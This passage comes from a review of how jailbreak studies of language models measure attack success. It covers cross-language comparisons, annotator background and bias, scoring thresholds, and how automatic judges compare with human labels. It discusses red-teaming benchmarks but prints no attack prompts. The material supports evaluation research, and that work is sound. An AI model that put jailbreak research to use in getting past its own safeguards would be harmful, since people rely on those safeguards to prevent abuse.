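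Researchers could separate the two explanations by having bilingual annotators rate both sets, or by translating a sample of responses so that each panel rates some from the other language. The authors work for Appen, a company that sells data annotation, so they have a commercial interest in recommending that developers pay for native-speaker testing and annotation before releasing a model. That interest is not a reason to reject the recommendation. Their data and analysis scripts are public, so other researchers can check the results.

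### Translated or natively written requests

As in the Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise, translated requests are easier to compare across languages, but locally written ones can reveal harms that English speakers overlook. Translation can also weaken an attack. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may have lost some persuasive force in Spanish, which would lower the attack success rate even if the safeguards were equally strong.

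Even the locally authored requests in TukaBench began in English. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) instead presents 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, on subjects that include family abuse and pressure at school. It doesn't report tests on any model. The prompts are all in standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that this could underestimate the risk, because people often express harmful ideas in dialect or slang.

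Researchers could include native requests and still compare languages by translating in both directions. Here are some invented results for a model tested that way:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Requests written by English speakers | 5% | 10% |
| Requests written by Swahili speakers | 15% | 40% |

Reading across a row shows the effect of language, and reading down a column shows the effect of content. A team that only translated English requests would report 10% for Swahili and miss the 40% for requests that Swahili speakers wrote themselves. A team that compared only the 5% and 40% figures would attribute the whole difference to language, although part of it comes from content.

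Most of the experiments so far fill only the top row. Akinode and colleagues come closer to filling the bottom row, because they put requests about African settings in both English and African languages. Zaghouani and colleagues provide English machine translations of the Albanian prompts, so another team could run both versions, but nobody systematically corrected the translations.

### Why one correction factor won't work

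In the data from Ford and colleagues, multiplying English ASRs by a fixed number gives poor estimates of the Spanish rates for two models. The overall factor from English to Spanish is 22.6 / 27.8, or 0.81, which predicts 41.1% for Pixtral Large and 25.4% for Qwen Omni. The measured Spanish rates were 32.0% and 35.6%. No positive factor could have predicted this reversal, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. If differences between the annotator panels caused the reversal, any conversion would also have to correct for those differences.

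The factors vary even more in TukaBench. The average ASR was 1.09 times as high in the African languages as in English, but the factor was 2.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 for Grok-4. A separate factor for each model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the factor also depends on the requests. For DeepSeek-3.2, it was 0.9 on the authored requests. On the original requests, the model's ASR was zero in English and 19.3% in the African languages, so multiplying the English rate by any factor would still give zero.

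## Who labels the data, and how much it matters

Annotators' backgrounds and preconceptions can affect a jailbreak study at three stages. People decide which posts count as jailbreaks and so enter the dataset. They write the codebook, which determines how common each technique appears to be. They also judge the responses, which determines the attack success rate (ASR).

According to *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper about a jailbreak defense, manual judging is often the most faithful method but usually relies on one annotator or very few. Only 13 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used any human annotation.

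The definition chosen at the first stage can change a dataset a great deal. Piet and colleagues, who wanted reusable templates, accepted only about a third of the prompts that an earlier collection had marked as jailbreaks. The effects of the codebook and the scoring are easiest to see in the study by Yu and colleagues, which describes both in detail.

### How Yu and colleagues built their codebook

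Three researchers each read the forum prompts and drew up their own list of categories and patterns. They compared and revised these lists until they agreed on five categories containing ten patterns. Two coders then sorted the prompts with the finished codebook, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.873.

Another team might still have drawn the categories differently. The codebook puts a persona with defined traits under "role play" and an imitation of a different AI model under "virtual AI simulation", but a prompt that asks the model to play an imaginary chatbot with no rules fits both. A team that saw the chatbot as another character might merge the two categories, and would then report that role play made up 80% of the prompts instead of 31%.

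### How the scoring threshold changes the result

The six annotators who judged the responses for Yu and colleagues had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke fluent English. They used four scores, shown here with replies to the forbidden lemon cake question:

| Score | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Detailed response | A full recipe with quantities and steps |
| 2 | General response | Advice to make a batter, add lemon and bake it |
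| 1 | Non-informative response | A cheerful promise of a recipe, with no recipe |
| 0 | Denial of request | A refusal |

Two annotators scored each response independently, and a third decided when they differed. The researchers trained the annotators with written guidelines and examples, and periodically reviewed a random subset of the scores. They don't report how often the first two annotators agreed, although they would have had the data to calculate it.

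The guidelines also leave room for interpretation. A response that offers general knowledge related to the request can count as "general", but general information also appears in the definition of "non-informative". An annotator could therefore reasonably give a paragraph on why bakers use lemon zest a 1 or a 2.

Whether such a disagreement matters depends on the threshold for success. Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets five responses, scored 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Yu and colleagues count any score above 0 as a success, so the ASR is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If only a detailed answer counted, it would be 1 out of 5, or 20%.

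If another annotator reads one of the 1s as a polite refusal and scores it 0, the ASR falls from 60% to 40% under the first rule and stays at 20% under the second. Scoring a reply 1 instead of 2 doesn't change the ASR under either rule.

Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A different version of the judge, which scored from 0 to 10, was much less sensitive to the threshold because it gave mostly 0s and 10s.

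The first author was the only human annotator in that study and followed labelling rules written after a trial run. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work. For fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. Treating these risks differently is sensible, but another annotator could reasonably have required working instructions for weapons and hacking.

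All eight automatic judges in that study agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator found. When successes are rare, judges can agree on most responses and still disagree on most of those that determine the ASR.

### When researchers label their own results

Researchers often label the data themselves. Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, tested ChatGPT with 30 questions about crimes, translated into 121 languages. Three master's students in computer science and a professor of software engineering labelled the answers, mostly working from Google Translate's English versions. Two people labelled each answer and discussed their differences, and a third resolved any remaining disagreements.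 The team gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

The team's location influenced the test. They took the questions from a list of US federal crimes, and acknowledge that some of these acts are legal elsewhere. When asked about a financial crime, ChatGPT sometimes suggested supposedly legal ways to do it. The team labelled these answers as either jailbreaks or "suspicious", depending on how much harm they thought the answers could do, without knowing whether the methods were legal where people speak the language.

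The team labelled 184 of the 3,630 answers in the main test as jailbreaks, or 5.1%. Subtracting the other published categories leaves 299 suspicious answers. If those also counted as jailbreaks, the rate would be 13.3%.

The five languages with the most jailbreaks also come near the start of the alphabet. Amharic, Arabic, Assamese and Azerbaijani had the most, followed by Bulgarian. Only a handful of the 121 languages begin with A, and there is no obvious reason for ChatGPT's safeguards to be weakest near the start of the alphabet. The team divided the answers among its four members, so perhaps whoever labelled the first batch was quicker to call an answer a jailbreak. The team may also have become stricter over time about what counted as a jailbreak, or there may have been a software error. The data are public, so another team could relabel a sample to check.

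*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese attacks on four commercial models. Two bilingual researchers with backgrounds in AI safety independently reviewed each of 38,400 responses, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. At 30 seconds per response, each reviewer would have needed 320 hours, or eight full-time weeks, so their standards could easily have shifted. The team did not calculate an agreement score, explaining that the number of prompts was small.

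The senior researcher also rechecked every response labelled as an acceptable answer, but not every response labelled as a success. This extra check could catch harmful answers that both reviewers had missed, but not harmless answers that both had marked as successes, so it could raise the ASR but not lower it.

With the full attack, GPT-4o's ASR was 38.5% in Chinese and 32.2% in English. The same two people judged both languages, which avoids the main problem in the study by Ford and colleagues, where separate panels rated English and Spanish. A bilingual reviewer can still be stricter in one language, and a small difference in strictness could explain the six-point gap.

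*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the choice of judge matters. It compares one human annotator with automatic graders on 618 responses to jailbreak attempts. The annotator counted 494 as successes (80%), while the graders counted 402 (65%). On 341 responses where the main grader's five judgments were split, it agreed with the annotator 56% of the time, which was no better than chance.

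The annotator relabelled 124 responses after a break and gave the same label 93% of the time. They seem to have applied a steady standard that differed from the graders', rather than labelling carelessly, but their consistency doesn't show which standard was better.

The researchers also deliberately filled the sample with difficult responses. When they used the human labels instead in one of their main tests, the ASR rose by no more than six points for any safeguard, and their conclusion stayed the same. Changing the annotator would probably affect a typical test less than the gap between 80% and 65% suggests.

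### Background and judgments of chatbot safety

These studies don't test whether people with different backgrounds would judge jailbreaks differently. The best evidence on how background affects judgments comes from research on general chatbot safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and racial groups, and removed 19 for poor work. Each of the remaining 104 rated the final reply in all 350 conversations.

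Raters for the DICES dataset answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe, even if its only fault was taking a political side or promoting a brand. DICES is therefore a weak guide to whether annotators would agree that a reply contains dangerous instructions.

Aroyo and colleagues also had labels from safety experts, who disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%, so the share labelled unsafe was 26 percentage points higher for the experts. The difference may also be partly due to the experts' better knowledge of the company's policies, since they worked in-house and wrote guidelines for raters.

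In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation from these data in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

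The example also shows why a majority vote doesn't remove the effect of background. If each member of a three-person panel independently says "unsafe" with probability p, the probability that the majority says so is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For a panel of White raters, p is 0.36 and the majority-vote probability is about 30%. For a panel of Black raters, p is 0.70 and the majority-vote probability is about 78%. Voting therefore widens the gap between the groups from 34 percentage points to roughly 49. Adding raters from the same group makes the label more predictable but moves it toward that group's majority view.

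To look for general patterns, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how strict each rater is and how unsafe each conversation seems. In simplified form,

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha + r_i + c_j + \text{background}_i + \text{error}_{ij}$$

where α is the overall level, r is the effect of rater i, and c is the effect of conversation j.

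Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but some combinations did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to give a rating other than "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to say "unsafe". These estimates come from small groups, with only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined.

A model with only rater and conversation effects explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding raters' background raised this to 60.4%. This suggests that knowing a person's demographics adds little once researchers have many ratings from them. Background could still matter, because each rater's individual effect already includes whatever their background contributes. The two figures may not cover exactly the same ratings, since 44 raters didn't report their race and the second model probably left them out.

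### Beliefs and politics

Demographic groups are a rough substitute for what people believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured beliefs directly. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then gave them questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows the correlations for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people:

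| Annotator's attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Believes hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Believes offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |

These are large correlations for a study of attitudes. The correlation of −0.57 means that annotators' scores on the racist-beliefs scale accounted for roughly a third of the variation in their average racism ratings. Annotators' race made less difference. Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White annotators gave 3.59.

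More conservative annotators rated prejudiced posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic. A single adjustment for how strict each annotator is would therefore make some of their labels worse.

A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to ordinary dataset work, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs still tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist, but the coefficient was only −0.185, and political leaning, gender and race had no significant association with the ratings. The coefficient isn't directly comparable with the earlier correlations because it comes from a different statistical model. The researchers also cut each questionnaire to one item, which measures beliefs less reliably and may have weakened the associations.

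*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examines labels for social media posts about US elections. The association between annotators' ideology and their labels, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), was 0.27 for speculation and 0.17 for hate speech. Speculation had the stronger link to ideology but also relatively high agreement between annotators, so decent agreement can hide a political pattern.

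An annotator's knowledge of the subject may matter more for dangerous technical content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes cases in which people's harm ratings for equivalent dangerous prompts differed by 100 points when only the wording changed. Raters who can't assess the danger may react to alarming words instead. People rated the prompts, not the model's answers, and the 100-point differences are extreme cases that don't show the usual size of the effect.

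### Would the same effects appear in jailbreak labels?

How far this evidence applies here probably depends on the type of request. Of the 161 requests that Yu and colleagues wrote, 37 concern hate speech, 20 explicit content and 23 misinformation. An annotator judging answers to these 80 requests may have to decide whether a text is hateful or a false story is believable, and the annotator's beliefs could easily influence that decision. Another 18 concern malware, where the annotator's ability to read code matters more.

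The effect of an annotator's background should also depend on the scoring rule. Political views shouldn't much affect whether an annotator recognises a plain refusal, so a rule that counts every non-refusal as a success should be less sensitive to background. But that rule also counts empty promises and irrelevant replies as successes. A rule that requires real harm measures something more important, though it leaves more to the annotator's interpretation.

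Personal beliefs should influence jailbreak labels less than they influenced labels in the studies of bias, because jailbreak researchers usually give annotators a rule to apply. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity. The size of the effect on jailbreak labels is still unknown.

### Human labels as the standard for automatic judges

Even when a program does the judging, researchers usually check it against labels from a few people. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, published in September, compared six automatic judges on two sets of human-labelled responses:

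| | JailbreakQR | JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 330 |
| Human labels | Failed, partial or successful | Failed or successful |
| Includes refusals | Yes | No |
| Models that produced the responses | 4 | 1 |
| Team that made it also proposed | JADES | JailMeter |

JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. For the lemon cake, it might check separately for the ingredients, the quantities and the baking time. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging them. The other judges came from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar, the last of which applies three criteria. Mu ran the same language model inside every judge except HarmBench's, which has its own classifier, so that the comparison would mostly reflect the judging methods.

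JADES came first on both sets, matching the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT's judge came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge matched 85.5% of the labels on JailMeter-Eva, but a judge that labeled every response a failure would have matched 77.9%, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes.

The error counts, which can be worked out from the published rates, are more revealing. On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's judge labeled 85 responses as successes, of which 55 matched the human labels, and it missed 18 other successes. JADES labeled 77 as successes, of which 67 matched, and missed six.

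Mu acknowledges that each test set came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, so a judge and its test set may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also performed best on the other team's set, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't come only from being tested on its own team's data.

Even so, both sets could be biased toward the same idea of success. JailMeter's annotators looked for a complete, clear and relevant answer, and JADES scores how much of the requested information a response supplies. If Yu and colleagues' annotators had supplied the human labels, counting every non-refusal as a success, a judge that requires useful content would have missed many of the "successes", and JADES might have ranked much lower with the same method.

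The two sets probably also treat incomplete answers differently. Mu counted "partial" successes in JailbreakQR as successes, while JailMeter's rule requires a complete answer. Half a lemon cake recipe could be labeled a success in one set and a failure in the other.

The original JailbreakQR annotators agreed well but not perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, so some of the judges' apparent errors may come from doubtful human labels. For JailMeter-Eva, three people checked 100 responses, and *JailMeter* presents their high agreement as proof that the criterion is objective. But as with the forum labels, annotators can agree and still be wrong. Both sets are entirely in English.

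The human check is even less independent when annotators follow the judge's own instructions. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses using guidelines that mirrored the prompt for the automatic judge, GPT-4o. The average kappa between the annotators and the judge was 0.64. This is a fair test of whether GPT-4o follows its instructions. But if the instructions leave out a kind of harm that matters in South Asia, the annotators and the judge will probably both miss it, and the kappa won't reveal the omission.

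### The case for treating disagreement as error

Aroyo and colleagues see differences between raters as diversity that a dataset should preserve. The opposing view is that a company or researcher sets a policy and annotators only apply it. If the policy bans lemon cake recipes, an annotator's own opinion of them is irrelevant. On this view, if two people label the same response differently, at least one of them has misapplied the policy, and the remedy is better training.

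Several jailbreak studies support this view. For *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process speech, two annotators judged 180 responses against OpenAI's usage policies and reached a kappa of 0.96. For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts used a fixed rubric and gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. These annotators agreed much more closely than the studies of offensiveness and general safety would suggest.

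Some of the disagreement in DICES also looks like error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that some raters judged the whole conversation when they should have judged only the final reply. Clearer instructions would fix that. Other raters called a reply unsafe because it changed the subject instead of refusing. Their instructions didn't settle whether that was acceptable, and better training can't help until someone decides.

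The argument for training is therefore strongest when the policy is detailed and the request is clear. Real policies are often vaguer, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with OpenAI's rules on political activity. *GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing jailbreak methods, reports that even its experts disagreed on about 46 of 700 responses, and it warns against treating expert labels as an absolute standard.

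Training also moves the influence of background from the annotators to whoever wrote the policy.

To test how much of the disagreement is error, researchers could recruit groups with different beliefs or from different countries, give them the same policy and training, and have them label the same jailbreak responses. If the groups' ASRs converged, most of the original difference was probably error or confusion. If a gap remained, the policy would still leave part of the decision to personal judgment.

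### Remedies and what they cost

More annotators reduce random error but quickly add hours of work. The 104 raters in DICES made 36,400 ratings of 350 conversations. At their median time of two minutes per rating, that comes to more than 1,200 hours. Three raters per conversation would have needed 35 hours.

A cheaper option is to use extra annotators only where judges disagree. In the test by Wan and colleagues, 112 responses would have needed extra annotators instead of 1,040. Little would have been lost, because one of the eight judges missed only three human-labelled successes, so the judges can't all have missed more than those three. This approach depends on having at least one judge that rarely misses a success.

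Publishing each annotator's labels takes almost no extra work and lets other researchers recalculate the ASR with a different threshold or voting rule. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example. The main drawback is the risk to annotators' privacy. Homan and colleagues merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters into a larger category to protect their identities. A jailbreak study with six annotators could hardly publish the age, race and politics behind each label without making people identifiable.

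Written criteria also make labelling cheaper. In their security leaderboard, Timm and colleagues counted a response as successful only if it was usable and relevant to the attacker's goal. Responses to technical requests also had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess their accuracy. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, with a kappa of 0.80. No expert had to check whether the instructions were correct, which saved money but allowed detailed, useless instructions to count as a success.

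The wording of instructions can have effects of its own, as Feffer and colleagues found with their AI attacker. Researchers who write criteria for annotators could test two versions on a small sample before choosing one.

Statistical models like the one Homan and colleagues used can separate strict annotators from lenient ones, but only if the annotators label some of the same items. Suppose annotator A labels all the responses to one attack and finds 40% successes, while B labels all the responses to another and finds 50%. The second attack looks stronger. But if both also label the same 100 other responses, and A finds 40 successes and B finds 50, a difference in strictness could explain the whole gap. Without those shared responses, there would be no way to tell whether the gap came from the annotators or the attacks.

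The labels in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of programs that detect harmful prompts, may partly reflect how strict each annotator was. Automatic classifiers had rated some prompts as between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. The researchers split that range into six bands and gave each band to a different university student. If the student with the highest band was lenient, those prompts would look safer than they were. All six students labelled a shared pilot set of 30 prompts, which helped them agree on a scale but is a small sample for measuring how strict each student was.

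Even when A and B label many of the same items, a statistical model can't determine which of them is right. It can put their labels on the same scale, but someone still has to choose the threshold for success. The judge-error formula has the same limit, because it corrects the ASR only toward the standard used in the human labels.

Domain experts are the best people to judge whether instructions would work. A chemist can spot a mistake that would make the instructions fail and that a computer scientist would miss. But experts are expensive, and knowing chemistry doesn't qualify someone to judge what counts as hate speech. For that, researchers may want annotators or testers from the groups the content targets.

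The work can harm those people. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study in which people tried to get models to produce stereotypes about their own groups. They became skilled at it after their first success, but the work increased their distress and lowered their regard for those groups. Researchers who recruit people for their experience of prejudice should plan for support, shorter sessions and an easy way to stop.
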